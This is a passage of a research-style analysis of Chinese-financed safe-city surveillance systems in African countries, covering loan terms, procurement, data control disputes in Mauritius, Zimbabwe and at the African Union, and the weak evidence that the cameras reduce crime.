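| Length, with grace period | 20 years, 5 of grace | 15 years, 3 of grace | 11 years, 2 of grace |
| Interest per $100 borrowed | $32.50 | $49 | $44 |
| Grant element at a 10% reference rate | 51% | 28% | 17% |
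| Grant element at a 7% reference rate | 36% | 12% | 4% |
| Grant element AidData publishes | 49.7% | 25.9% | 2.9% |

The last row mixes two methods. AidData's figures for Ghana and for Cameroon's 2018 loan are close to those in the 10% row, but its 2.9% for Cameroon's 2019 loan, which it labels an OECD grant equivalent, is close to the figure in the 7% row. Comparing Ghana's 49.7% with that 2.9% therefore exaggerates the gap, though Ghana got by far the better deal at either reference rate.

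Cheap loans don't seem to explain why Cameroon chose Huawei. It may have preferred the product, or the pilot of 70 Huawei cameras from 2014 may have made it harder to switch suppliers, since any new equipment would have had to work with those cameras. Côte d'Ivoire's case is similar. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $57.1 million preferential buyer’s credit for Phase 1*, Eximbank lent the country $57.1 million in 2016 for a Huawei system in Abidjan with 1,000 cameras and 270 kilometres of fibre, and the Bank of China financed the second and third phases. Subsidising the first phase and financing later ones through a commercial bank would fit a strategy of lock-in. But the interest rate on the Eximbank loan is unknown, and two countries are weak evidence of a strategy.

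### Who starts a project

ADF Magazine quotes IDS researchers as writing that the loans are conditional on buying Chinese technology and services. That description is accurate, but the dates suggest that governments start looking for systems to buy before a bank offers money, and the description can give the opposite impression.

In Mauritius the seller made the first move. Huawei sent the government an unsolicited bid for a safe-city project in 2015, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project*. Contracts followed in December 2017 and the Eximbank loan in April 2018. The borrower was Mauritius Telecom, in which the state holds a minority share, and the government guaranteed the debt. Ghana had also borrowed from Eximbank for police equipment before Alpha's second phase. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $123.4 million preferential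 buyer’s credit for Phase 2* covers a 2013 loan for a security radio network built by ZTE, at 2% over 20 years. In every case with known dates, the contract came first:

| Project | Supplier | Contract | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, police communications | ZTE | August 2010 | December 2010 |
| Ghana, security radio | ZTE | October 2011, amended October 2013 | October 2013 |
| Cameroon, phase 1 | Huawei | February 2017 | February 2018 |
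| Mauritius, safe city | Huawei | December 2017 | April 2018 |
| Ghana, Alpha phase 2 | Huawei and CMEC | December 2018 | December 2019 |

A ministry may sign a contract because it already expects a Chinese loan, so signing before the loan is agreed doesn't prove that the banks had no influence on the choice. The sequence does suggest that the vendor and a security ministry settled the equipment list between them. The vendor may also help with financing, as CSIS mentions a Huawei financing programme for smart cities.

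The loans tie borrowers to Chinese suppliers in general, and Eximbank financed both ZTE and Huawei in Ghana. The companies are rivals. Hangwei Li, who interviewed Zambian officials and Chinese companies, heard repeated complaints that Huawei, ZTE and the television company StarTimes lobbied ministries to reopen each other's contracts. In *The China Question in Zambia's Digital Development*, Li concludes that "China" is not a single actor there. A government that wants a loan from Beijing can still play one Chinese firm off against another if it holds a tender.

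Guinea is the latest country to borrow. Its government first signed a framework agreement worth €50 million, with Chinese finance and Huawei as the builder. According to Imedias' *Guinea Safe City*, the planning minister, Ismaël Nabé, said that prosperity required security for citizens and investments. On 13 March 2026 the transitional council signed an agreement for $56 million, ADF Magazine reported. This agreement is probably the Eximbank loan Shinn describes, which pays for surveillance equipment at 324 sites in eight cities. Governments usually give reasons like Nabé's, which don't show whether the ministry or Huawei first proposed the project.

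### Who can stop one

Zambia provides more evidence of the buyer's power than any other country, because its governments have stopped two Chinese-backed digital projects and later revived one of them. In January 2013 the home affairs ministry signed a $210 million contract with ZTE for cameras in Lusaka, without an open tender. By September the minister, Edgar Lungu, had cancelled it under pressure from corruption allegations. *Zambia cancels $210mn CCTV contract* (Malakata, 2013) reports that Lungu also asked the Anti-Corruption Commission and the auditor general to examine the deal. The ministry had wanted to link driving licences to bank accounts and debit fines electronically, an idea that came from the buyer's side as far as anyone has reported.

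The cancellation lasted about three years. In April 2015, under President Lungu, a deputy minister announced that the government would reconsider the bid. China Development Bank, China's other big policy bank, lent $178.5 million in October 2016, and ZTE got a new contract. The loan is exactly 85% of the old $210 million price, so the corruption scandal doesn't seem to have lowered the cost. Construction began in December 2017.

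Hakainde Hichilema's government, which took office in August 2021, inherited the project and a debt crisis. It halted all pending digital projects except the cameras. ITWeb's *Zambia presses ahead with controversial US$210m CCTV camera project* (2022) reports the official reason, that the work was 98% complete. The home affairs minister, Jack Mwiimbu, called the price too high, said a government of his party would never have considered the project, and promised a cost review.

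In the same year the government cancelled the second phase of Smart Zambia, a $333.2 million Huawei project for broadband and online public services. Smart Zambia had begun in 2015 with an Eximbank loan. Li recounts that the procurement authority was brought in to approve the contract only after it had been signed. Under Hichilema, officials in the finance ministry and elsewhere demanded tougher analysis of costs and questioned expansions that relied heavily on surveillance. But the new government also replaced many civil servants who knew how to deal with Chinese vendors, and their successors complained to Li that project documents were missing. A government can evidently stop a Chinese-financed project, but this is much harder once the towers are built and it owes the debt whether or not it cancels.

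Neither cancellation ended Zambia's relationship with Huawei. In May 2026 the government agency that runs Smart Zambia signed a memorandum with the company on AI for 25 ministries. Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership* reports that the two sides will jointly invest in a national data centre and that Huawei plans to help train about 5,000 young people in three years. The memorandum is not a camera contract. The World Bank is funding Zambia's digital identity programme with a $100 million loan.

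On 19 December 2022 Ghana's government announced that it would suspend payments on its Eurobonds, its commercial loans and most of its loans from other states. In 2023 it stopped paying Eximbank on the Alpha loan, and the bank suspended the project and withheld the undrawn $28.6 million. Ghana was still in the grace period, so it owed only interest, about $4.3 million a year on what it had drawn. It kept the cameras and data centres bought with the other $170.8 million, and AidData notes that the project was "substantially completed" by February 2024.

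AidData cites World Bank statistics showing that Ghana was $908 million behind on payments to official Chinese creditors in 2020. Eximbank still released the Alpha money from that year until mid-2022, and stopped only after Ghana had defaulted on nearly all its creditors. Some of the arrears may have been owed to other Chinese lenders. Even so, if Eximbank had wanted to use the loan as leverage, it had a good excuse two years earlier and did not use it.

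Reddy (2026), in *How Beijing's Africa ambitions, financed by China's mega banks, triggered a crisis*, reports, based on documents, that Chinese banks took a hard line when Zambia's repayments came due. The investigation concerns Zambia's finances and electricity supply, and the banks were pressing for repayment.

Parliaments and courts mostly acted late. Ghana's Parliament voted before the loan, but eleven months after the ministry had signed the contract. In Nigeria, the House of Representatives investigated the ZTE award in 2011, after the loan agreement. The Federal High Court ordered the anti-corruption agency to look into it in 2014, and in 2019 it let a civil society group investigate how the government had used the money. By then Eximbank had paid out the whole loan, and the network had been idle for years.

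None of the terms that AidData records for these loans concerns policing. They cover interest, fees, dates and the contract that the money may pay for, and no suspension followed a dispute about how police used the cameras. This evidence is limited because AidData publishes summaries of the agreements, which would not show whether a Chinese diplomat had raised the debt in a private meeting. The loans give lenders a motive and an opportunity to shape police practice, but so far there is no recorded instance of a lender doing so. The lender's documented power is over which country the equipment comes from and whether the loan continues to be paid out.

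### The Chinese lenders are state banks

State-owned banks made every Chinese loan described above. China Eximbank and China Development Bank are policy banks, which the state uses to serve its aims, while the Bank of China lends commercially. Some press reports, including ADF Magazine's and Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), say that private Chinese banks finance these systems, which is wrong for these loans. Both attribute the statement to the IDS study. Wakabi, who co-edited the study, much more accurately called the lenders "state-linked" in his interview with CIVICUS.

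The distinction matters because a private bank would hardly have lent to Ghana for 20 years at 2.5%. The Chinese state accepted a poor return, presumably in exchange for something else, most obviously the orders for Chinese companies that the tied loan guarantees. CSIS makes the opposite mistake when it calls Huawei a state-owned enterprise. AidData lists Huawei as private and ZTE as state-owned, so in Ghana's Alpha contract a state bank paid both a private company and a state-owned one.

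The private lenders on record, including Barclays Bank of Ghana and Citi, have Western names. Citi's UK branch lent Zambia $78.6 million for its safe-city project in 2017, according to AidData. China Development Bank had left only $31.5 million of the old contract price uncovered, so it is unclear what the other $47 million of Citi's loan was for. Nobody argues that the loan gave Citi a say in how the police watch Lusaka, so lending alone can't give a Chinese bank one. The argument that a Chinese bank has a say must rest on the bank and the supplier answering to the same government.

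The Citi loan may also explain why estimates of Zambia's safe-city spending differ. In 2023 Roberts put it at over $250 million, while the 2026 study gives $210 million. The two loans total $257 million, so the older figure might be the amount borrowed and the newer one the contract price.

### What the $2 billion counts

The best-known number about these systems is the IDS total of $2 billion for 11 countries. News reports give it as "at least $2 billion" or $2.1 billion, and Roberts told the magazine *Jeune Afrique* that it was "nearly $2 billion". The country figures that Ozibo lists add up to $1.926 billion, from nine countries, because the study found no cost for Algeria or Rwanda. Dividing each cost by the number of cameras shows how little the figures have in common:

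| Country | Cost, $ million | Cameras | Cost per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | $47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | $110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | $110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | $131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | $38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | $334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | $327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | $10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | Not specified | – |

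Senegal can't have paid 34 times as much as Egypt for the same thing. Some of these sums must include radio networks, buildings or years of service, and others may leave out most of the system.

Nigeria's figure is the largest and the most doubtful. The study describes it as spending on facial recognition and number-plate reading, but the sum equals the price of ZTE's 2010 contract for the National Public Security Communication System. *Nigeria Emerges as Africa’s Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology* (Onyeagoro, 2026) puts that project at the centre of the total. The system was mainly a telephone network for the police and other agencies, with 675 base stations and capacity for 1.5 million lines. The contract also covered police databases, an emergency number, video conferencing between police commands, and about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos. Nothing in AidData's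 description of the cameras involves AI.

The study's count of 10,000 Nigerian cameras seems to come from a different project. Onyeagoro reports that Lagos State added 10,000 cameras with facial recognition in 2019. If the table counts those cameras, it pairs the cost of a federal phone network with a state government's cameras and omits the price of the facial recognition system.

The study's spending figure for Mauritius matches the total of two leases. In December 2017 the police agreed to rent the cameras and command centre from Mauritius Telecom for $410 million over 20 years and a radio system for $46 million, a total of $456 million. The camera lease requires an advance of $13 million, then $16.6 million a year for seven years and $21.6 million a year for the remaining 13. Even if the fees began at signing and never paused, Mauritius would have paid roughly $190 million by the end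 of 2026, less than half of what the study counts as spent.

Eximbank's loan for the same system was only $73.7 million. The leases run for two decades and presumably include upkeep and the telecom company's margin, but the parties kept the contracts confidential, and AidData gives no breakdown. The debt seems to reach the police budget through the yearly camera fee, which rises by $5 million after seven years. Eximbank's grace period is also seven years, and repaying the principal in 13 equal yearly payments would then cost Mauritius Telecom $5.7 million each.

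The $2 billion total is therefore too low, partly because even the nine countries with figures have incomplete public accounts, as IPS notes. But it overstates spending on AI surveillance. Nigeria's $470 million and the Mauritian radios alone make up 27% of the total, and neither has any recorded AI. Much of the rest also went on ordinary equipment. Zambia's $210 million project, for example, included over 35 communication towers and radio systems in 116 districts, according to ITWeb. No government has published a separate price for the recognition software, so outsiders can't say what share of the $2 billion is AI, though Ghana's equipment list suggests it is small.

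Roberts told *Jeune Afrique* that the African market could reach $10 billion. That estimate's credibility depends largely on what one thinks the first $2 billion bought. A proper total for AI surveillance would exclude Nigeria's police telephones, include the Lagos cameras, and count the Mauritian leases year by year.

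## Who controls the data under the contracts

AidData has recorded the exact amounts of many of the loans for safe-city systems, but nobody has comparable records for the footage. To find out who controls it, one would want contracts that state who owns the recordings, where the servers are, who may log in, how long the recordings are kept, who maintains the software, and which of these terms are secret. Very few African governments have published a contract with a supplier, so most answers come from officials' statements, court testimony and leaks.

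### Ghana's open loan agreement

Ghana is unusually open, and AidData notes that anyone can read China Eximbank's loan agreement for Alpha in full. AidData's summary of the agreement lists no terms on data or policing. This absence doesn't mean much, because a bank that pays for cameras mainly needs to know what it is paying for and when it will be repaid. Rules about footage belong in the supply contract, or in a maintenance agreement that the two sides may sign much later.

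The project description answers some of the six questions, since it places the servers in Accra and Kumasi and gives several security agencies their own command centres. The equipment list also includes one "storage extension", with no capacity given. With that figure, a citizen could estimate how long Ghana can keep the footage, since a month of video from 8,400 cameras would fill nearly 11,000 terabytes at the rate assumed earlier. The description does not cover who owns the recordings or who maintains the video analysis software after Huawei installs it.

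### Mauritius kept its leases from the auditor

When Mauritius's National Audit Office asked for the two leases under which the police rent the safe-city system from Mauritius Telecom, the police said they could not hand them over because both contained mutual non-disclosure clauses. AidData records that the auditors saw only extracts. The constitution gives the Director of Audit access to all documents relating to the public accounts. The office reported that the clauses took this access away and that their constitutionality "is questionable".

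Because of the secrecy, the auditors could not verify about 760 million rupees in payments that the police had made by June 2020, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021). They also found no evidence that anyone had checked whether the lease payments were fair, although the government had awarded the contract without competition.

*Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers*, a column by Lex in the *Mauritius Times* about the anti-corruption commission (ICAC), quotes the clause from one of the leases. Each side promised not to pass the other's proprietary information to any third party without written authorisation from an officer of the disclosing side. Both signatories were Mauritian, and on this wording either could have asked the other for permission to show the auditors the papers. The clause is therefore poor evidence that China imposed the secrecy.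 Huawei may have insisted on confidentiality in its own contract with Mauritius Telecom, but the police had also accepted terms the government had already used in fuel contracts.

Pravind Jugnauth, then prime minister, told Parliament that the auditor should have asked the Attorney General for advice. Lex replied that the audit law provides for this when the meaning of an "enactment" is in doubt, and a clause in a lease is hardly an enactment. The same law lets the auditor demand explanations from any public officer. Lex's argument seems stronger, since the parties to a contract can't normally remove a power that the constitution gives to someone else.

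In June 2020 Jugnauth told Parliament that the police controlled the data and that a deputy commissioner was the official data controller, the person legally responsible for it. Later that year a judicial inquiry examined the death of Soopramanien Kistnen, an agent of the governing party and an alleged murder victim, and it emerged that footage from the system had gone missing. Police officers told the inquiry that Mauritius Telecom held the data. On 10 December the company announced that the data was at the Government Online Centre, a state facility under the ICT ministry, according to L'Express' *From biometric ID cards to Safe City cameras* (2021).

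These statements conflict less than they seem to if each describes a different job. The police may decide what happens to the footage while the company runs the equipment and the ministry houses the servers. Mauritius Telecom's *About Safe City* calls the company the "Technology Infrastructure provider" and describes video storage as part of the project. A service level agreement usually divides such jobs by setting out what the host of the servers must do and for whom. The agreement for the servers was still unfinished on 28 January 2021, 17 months after the government had opened the command centre. By then footage was coming in from 756 sites. When recordings disappeared, the police, the company and the ministry had no final document establishing who should have kept them.

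Jugnauth was clearer about the watch-list. He said trained police officers would upload pictures of wanted people, "habitual criminals" and missing persons, and the facial recognition would run only then. He denied that the system used the national identity card database. Osman Mahomed, an opposition MP, asked what database it would use instead. Jugnauth had himself gone to court against the card while in opposition. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his case and another that the state could not keep cardholders' fingerprints in a central database, and the government erased them. Ram Seegobin, a campaigner against the card, said the state went on collecting photographs.

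AidData's account of the audit dispute ends with the police waiting for the Attorney General's advice. By August 2022, the public dispute was over who was to blame for the project. Ministers said that Sherry Singh, the former head of Mauritius Telecom, had pushed it through. L'Express replied in *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* (2022) that Jugnauth had defended it in Parliament many times. The dispute did not stop the installation, since the IDS count for 2026 slightly exceeds the 4,000 cameras originally planned.

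### The faces Zimbabwe promised to CloudWalk

By every account, the footage from Mauritius was kept on the island. The best-known claim that African data went to China concerns Zimbabwe. In the spring of 2018, Zimbabwe signed a framework agreement with CloudWalk, a facial recognition start-up from Guangzhou. The agreement covered security at airports and stations, a financial network and a national database of faces, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*.

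In July of that year, Foreign Policy's *Beijing's Big Brother Tech Needs African Faces* reported that under the deal Zimbabwe would send CloudWalk data on millions of faces, which the company would use to train its software on darker skin. Developers had trained most such software on lighter faces, so a large African collection was valuable. CloudWalk declined to say how much the deal was worth. Eric Olander, founder of the China Africa Project, said Zimbabwe's leaders were getting technology they could not otherwise afford in exchange for "the data of their own people".

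There is good evidence that CloudWalk's agreement required Zimbabwe to send images from the network to the company's offices in China. The US Treasury, which sanctioned CloudWalk in December 2021, described the agreement this way. *China's Digital Silk Road Is Looking More Like an Iron Curtain* (Prasso 2019) had reported a similar account nearly three years earlier from Shingi Magada, a consultant who helped broker the deal.

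Whether any faces were sent is much less certain. Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*, the earliest report, from May 2018, draws on an interview that Yao Zhiqiang, a CloudWalk research director, gave to the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The company was then training its software on data it had collected itself and waiting for Zimbabwe's database. In July, Foreign Policy reported that the deal was on hold until after the elections. Magada then told Prasso that it had stalled because the government asked for a discount when it learned that the faces would go to China. "We were just giving away our data," Magada said. Hikvision made a competing offer. Magada's account suggests that no faces had been sent by the end of 2018, since a government that had already sent them would have had little left to bargain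 with.

Later accounts are more definite about the transfer but rest on weaker evidence. Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* states it as fact in the headline, while the text says only that CloudWalk is "getting nearer" to a database. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) says the company was already harvesting the data of millions of people from biometric voter registration. However, the voter registration contracts went to other firms. According to Baker's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe*, the China-based Laxton Group won the order for the registration kits, and the American company Ipsidy won the contract for removing duplicate voters.

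Travers's *Algorithmic Coloniality* (2024), based on interviews and surveys with Zimbabwean experts, treats the transfer as confirmed and cites the Foreign Policy article as part of its evidence. That article mostly describes the transfer as still to come, but near the end it says CloudWalk already has access to the data. Travers also reads Yao's interview as an admission that the company was using Zimbabwe's data, which is hard to reconcile with Biometric Update's summary from the time. The interview is no longer on the newspaper's site. Zheng, in *Capturing the Face*, calls the interview the key source that confirmed the transfer, and believes the transfer happened. One of Travers's informants said evidence was emerging that CloudWalk had trained its software on Zimbabwean faces, but did not say what the evidence was.

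Zimbabwe's promise to send images of faces is well documented, but there is little good evidence that it sent them. It may have sent some later or by an unreported route, and Travers notes that the current status of the agreement is unclear. According to Magada, the government objected to the price, and the people whose faces were on offer had no say. Kuda Hove of the Media Institute of Southern Africa told Foreign Policy that no law or regulator gave them a way to hold the government to account.

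### Two leaks at the African Union

The other famous allegation concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and a Chinese company built. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde*, citing anonymous sources inside the organisation, reported that its servers had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. from 2012 to January 2017. A computer specialist had noticed that traffic peaked when the offices were empty. Security staff then found microphones in desks and walls. China's ambassador to the organisation called the story "ridiculous and preposterous", and the organisation's new chairman denied knowing of any such thing.

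New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack* (2019) reviews the evidence on the leak of data from the headquarters. The *Financial Times* confirmed the leak from its own sources, but nobody has published a technical explanation of how the data left. *Le Monde* wrote of backdoors, which are hidden ways in built on purpose, but gave no proof that they were deliberate. Charles Clancy, a former researcher at the US National Security Agency, told Congress that the Chinese military could have installed its own tools without the supplier's knowledge. Documents from Edward Snowden indicated that British intelligence had spied on the African Union's communications in 2009 and 2010.

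Huawei had supplied most of the computer systems. A spokesperson told the BBC that its data centre facilities there had no "storage or data transfer functions". But on its own website, the company had described a system that "deployed all computing and storage resources in the AU's central data center". Both statements can be true only if the spokesperson meant something narrow, such as the rooms, power and cooling. This conflict is a reason to distrust the denial, but it does not prove that Huawei took part.

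The African Union publicly denied the report that China had bugged its headquarters, but acted as though it were true. It bought its own servers and turned down China's offer to configure them, according to *Le Monde* passages reproduced in Opalo (2018), *China bugged the African Union headquarters between 2012-2017*. It also encrypted its communications more heavily.

A second leak, this time of camera footage, followed two years later. On 17 January 2020 Japan's computer emergency team warned the African Union about odd traffic from its network. Within days the African Union's technicians found that hackers had rigged basement servers to copy footage from cameras in offices, corridors, car parks and meeting rooms. Reuters' *Suspected Chinese hackers stole camera footage from African Union* (2020) is based on a five-page internal memo, which is much firmer evidence than *Le Monde* had. The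 memo attributed the theft to a Chinese group nicknamed Bronze President, and the security company Secureworks said it had strong evidence that the group worked from China. The Chinese mission responded that the African Union had never mentioned being hacked. According to CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2020)*, an entry in a NATO-affiliated centre's collection of cases, it is unclear whether the two leaks are linked.

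The footage that leaked in 2020 was stored on the organisation's own premises, on servers in an older building across the road from the one China had built. The thieves did not need a contract to get it, and nothing in Reuters' account shows that a supplier helped them.

### What China's intelligence law adds

Officials who warn against Huawei often cite Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017), which obliges any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law". Du and Yu (2020), who summarise Chinese statutes in English, write that intelligence bodies may also require organisations to give them the necessary help. Article 7 does not distinguish between data in China and data abroad.

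Huawei says that Chinese law gives the government no power to make telecoms companies install listening devices, and that nobody has ever asked it to do intelligence work. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) compares that assurance with the text of Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law. Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and told the British parliament that the London firm Clifford Chance had reviewed it. But Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* found that the review carries a disclaimer that it is not a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies.

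The Financial Times reported that Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that the country's organisations must assist intelligence work but gave the usual assurance that its companies abroad obey local law. In 2018 Zimbabwe's information act covered neither biometric data nor transfers across borders, so a company could have obeyed it and still taken facial data out of the country.

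This law's duty to assist is documented, but there is no public case of a Chinese agency using it to get footage from an African safe-city system. Such a request would work only if the company could reach the data, which depends on how the system is maintained.

### Why servers at home don't settle it

Governments and vendors usually answer these worries by pointing to where the servers are. Huawei, for example, promises data localisation. It built Zambia's national data centre, which handles all government data. The centre's general manager, Zeko Mbumwae, told Prasso that officials weren't worried about Chinese spying. "Once someone's built you a home, you change the locks," Mbumwae said. "That's what we did."

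Local storage helps because it rules out an arrangement like CloudWalk's, in which copies routinely go to China, and lets a local judge or regulator send someone to inspect the machines. But an engineer with a password can still read a disk from another continent. Revoking the old passwords doesn't change the software, which the builder wrote and continues to update.

Suppose the face-matching software in a command centre fails, and the local technician can't repair it because the code belongs to the vendor. An engineer at the vendor's support centre connects over the internet with an administrator's account, copies error logs and a few sample images to find the fault, and installs a corrected version. This is ordinary maintenance, but while connected the engineer can open, copy or delete almost anything on the system, and the new version will still have the same access after the connection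 closes. Encrypting the disks and cables gives little protection, because the software needs unencrypted images to recognise faces.

A buyer can limit this access through a contract requiring that a local officer open and watch each session, that the system log every file the engineer copies, and that the vendor hand over new versions for testing before anyone installs them. Without such terms, the customer has to trust Huawei's statement that it has no access to customers' systems. The Strategist's *China's AI deployment in Africa poses risks to security and sovereignty* notes that Huawei often proposes continuing technical support, "possibly permitting the firm to gather and store data". Nobody has documented Huawei doing so in an African camera system. The African Union depended on Chinese technicians even after the scandal. When a power failure knocked out part of its network in June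 2020, they repaired it, and a former official told Reuters that this was one reason a protest over the stolen footage was unlikely.

Somebody would notice a city's worth of video leaving the country, but the valuable part of the data is tiny. The table uses the 8,400 cameras and 500,000 faces a day from the earlier examples, with assumed sizes of 2 kilobytes for the string of numbers that represents a face, 50 kilobytes for a small photograph, and 100 bytes for each of a million plate readings.

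| One day's data | Size | Average connection needed to send it abroad |
|---|---|---|
| All the video | 360 terabytes | 33,600 megabits a second |
| A small photograph of every face | 25 gigabytes | 2.3 megabits a second |
| The string of numbers for every face | 1 gigabyte | 0.09 megabits a second |
| Every plate reading, with time and place | 0.1 gigabytes | 0.01 megabits a second |

A day's photographs, strings and plate readings would together use less bandwidth than the video from one street camera, so a thief could easily hide the transfer. The hackers who targeted the African Union in 2020 sent their copies during office hours, mixed in with normal traffic, and even paused for lunch. The African Union learned of the theft only because a researcher in Japan found the traffic while examining the hackers' old infrastructure.

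Storing the data in the country also does not settle who may use them. Zimbabwe opened a National Data Centre in February 2021 with Chinese help, and Travers reports that the government is linking it to the databases of state institutions, including surveillance data. Her informants could not say who had access to the images from street cameras. Earlier Zimbabwean research that she cites found that city councils and the security forces both claimed to own the images.

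## What the systems have been used for

The police usually use the footage, whoever owns it. Governments say they buy safe-city systems to fight crime, while critics say the police mostly use them to watch political opponents. Almost nobody has collected the data needed to test the governments' claim. The evidence for the critics' claim is strong in Uganda but much weaker in most other countries, and the two best-known cases involved telephones, not street cameras.

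### The 46% claim

Nairobi was the site of Huawei's first safe-city project in Africa, according to the magazine Coda Story, and the company has used it as an advertisement. Huawei (2016) said the result was a 46% fall in crime between 2014 and 2015 "in areas covered by the Safe City project" in Nairobi and Mombasa, citing the Kenyan police's annual report. Some later accounts omitted that the figure applied only to covered areas. For example, *Huawei's surveillance tech in Kenya* (Francois, 2020) described a 46% drop in Nairobi.

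Police statistics for Nairobi and Mombasa do not show a fall in crime close to 46%. CSIS found that the National Police Service had recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi in 2015 and a slight rise in Mombasa. Francois cites national statistics bureau figures showing that reported crimes in Nairobi rose 10%, from 6,732 in 2014 to 7,434 in 2017. If crime had fallen 46% across the whole city, Nairobi would have had about 3,600 reported crimes in 2015, and that number would have had to double by 2017.

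Huawei's figure could still be right for the streets with cameras. If those streets had a fifth of Nairobi's reported crime, a 46% fall there would cut the city's total by only 9%, which might explain the smaller fall that the police recorded. Mombasa's rise is harder to explain this way. Checking the claim would require a map of the covered areas and crime counts for each, before and after the cameras went up.

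The 10% rise in recorded crime isn't good evidence against the cameras either. If Nairobi's population grew by 3% a year, recorded crime per person barely changed between 2014 and 2017. Recorded crime also depends on whether victims call the police. Before the system was installed, Nairobi's police could take hours to respond, and people may report more crimes once they expect somebody to come.

Other marketing figures are impossible to check. CSIS describes a presentation in which Huawei claimed that, in an unnamed "XX Safe City", violent crime fell by 15%, the police cleared 45% more cases, and "citizen satisfaction" rose from 60.2% to 98.3%. The presentation gave neither a date nor a source. The number of customers is also uncertain. In 2019 Huawei claimed 230 cities in 90 countries on its website, according to BloombergQuint's *Huawei’s Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like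 Hype*, while the company's figure in The Wall Street Journal (2019) was 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions. CSIS found 73 agreements in 52 countries.

### The hotel attack of January 2019

Defenders of the Nairobi system can make a better case from its use during a siege than from the crime totals. On 15 January 2019, Al-Shabaab gunmen attacked an upscale hotel in the city. According to Francois, the command centre used real-time tracking to find the nearest first responders, sent them in, and retraced the route of the attackers' vehicle. The siege ended in less than 24 hours. David Mwangi, a police officer who works with the system, had no doubt that it made "a difference between life and death" for many people that day.

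Francois's sources for the claim that the system saved lives are Mwangi, who was still at police college and watched the attack on television, and Adam Lane, the public affairs director at Huawei, which sold the system. The claim is plausible, because police who can see where their patrols are should reach a hotel faster. But in Francois's account, the useful parts were the radios, the location tracking and the recorded video. Francois doesn't mention facial recognition in connection with the attack.

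Police also used the cameras during Pope Francis's 2015 visit to Kenya, when policing efficiency and the detention rate rose significantly, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. More detentions are a benefit only if police detained the right people, which the rate alone doesn't show.

Thomas Lynch, an industry analyst who visited Nairobi before and after the installation, told Francois that the system had "decreased crime significantly" and that people felt safer moving around. Lane claimed only that Huawei's product helps with prevention and response, and said it cannot address causes of crime such as lighting, drug use, unemployment and inequality.

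### What a fair test would need

The simplest mistake is to compare a place only with its own past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government puts cameras in one district and leaves a similar one without them:

| | Crimes, year before | Crimes, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with cameras | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Similar district without cameras | 1,000 | 850 | −15% |

Crime fell by 15% in the district without cameras, so the district with cameras would probably have had about 850 crimes without them. The cameras therefore prevented at most 50 crimes, or about 6% of that total, though a vendor would advertise the full 20% drop.

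Even that 6% could be due to chance. With counts of this size, two districts where the cameras had no effect would differ by up to about 13% in either direction in 19 out of 20 comparisons, and real crime figures vary more than this simple calculation assumes. A single pair of districts therefore can't show whether the cameras have a modest effect. An evaluator would need data from several districts over several years.

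Police tend to install cameras where crime has recently been bad, and crime often falls after a very bad year whatever anybody does. Criminals may also move a few streets away, so the evaluator has to count crimes around the covered area too. Because recorded crime depends on reporting, it would also help to ask a random sample of residents each year whether they had been robbed or attacked.

A test of whether these systems reduce crime must also measure how many cameras work. Many of Ghana's installed cameras had no power or connection in 2021, and Nigeria's federal police network lay idle for years. Such systems may have failed to reduce crime because they were off, and that failure wouldn't show what a working system could do.

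Governments could run this test cheaply because they install cameras in phases. Kenya planned to extend its system to Kisumu, Nakuru and Eldoret, so those cities could have served as the comparison for Nairobi while they waited. Some other purposes are even easier to check than crime reduction. Cameroon's cameras are also meant to record accidents and drivers who run red lights, according to Biometric Update's *Cameroon live facial recognition project still trying to identify a banker* (the "banker" is a lender for the project's second phase). A traffic engineer could count both at a few junctions before and after the cameras are installed.

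The IDS researchers found "no compelling evidence" that smart surveillance had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of their 11 countries. Roberts, who co-edited the study, saw no effort in those countries to measure effectiveness, ADF Magazine reported. The finding is therefore little evidence either way, though people often quote it as proof that the cameras don't work. It is still a serious criticism of governments that have spent about $2 billion on the technology.

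Court records show that prosecutors have secured few convictions or other results from surveillance footage, according to CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a law firm's summary of the study. If the systems solved many robberies, some of the footage should turn up in trials. But police can use a recording to find a suspect and then rely on a witness or a confession in court, so counting trials will miss part of the benefit.

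The researchers' argument is weaker when they question why governments bought the systems. IPS reports their view that Zambia and Senegal bought them despite having no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges. Wakabi, the other editor, spoke more cautiously to CIVICUS of "relatively low terrorism threats". Lusaka and Dakar do have robberies, and a government may want cameras for those. Biometric Update reports that the Open Society Foundation funded the study, and both editors work on digital rights, so readers might expect them to be hard on the police. The governments could respond by publishing an evaluation.

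At least one officer has been accused of using the systems for private business. In May 2016 *The Nairobian* reported that a private auctioneer had colluded with a senior traffic officer in Nairobi's command centre to track down people who had defaulted on loans and seize their property. Francois, who recounts the story, gives no outcome. If the report is true, the officer needed only access to the camera feeds, not facial recognition.

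### Bobi Wine's messages and Zambia's bloggers

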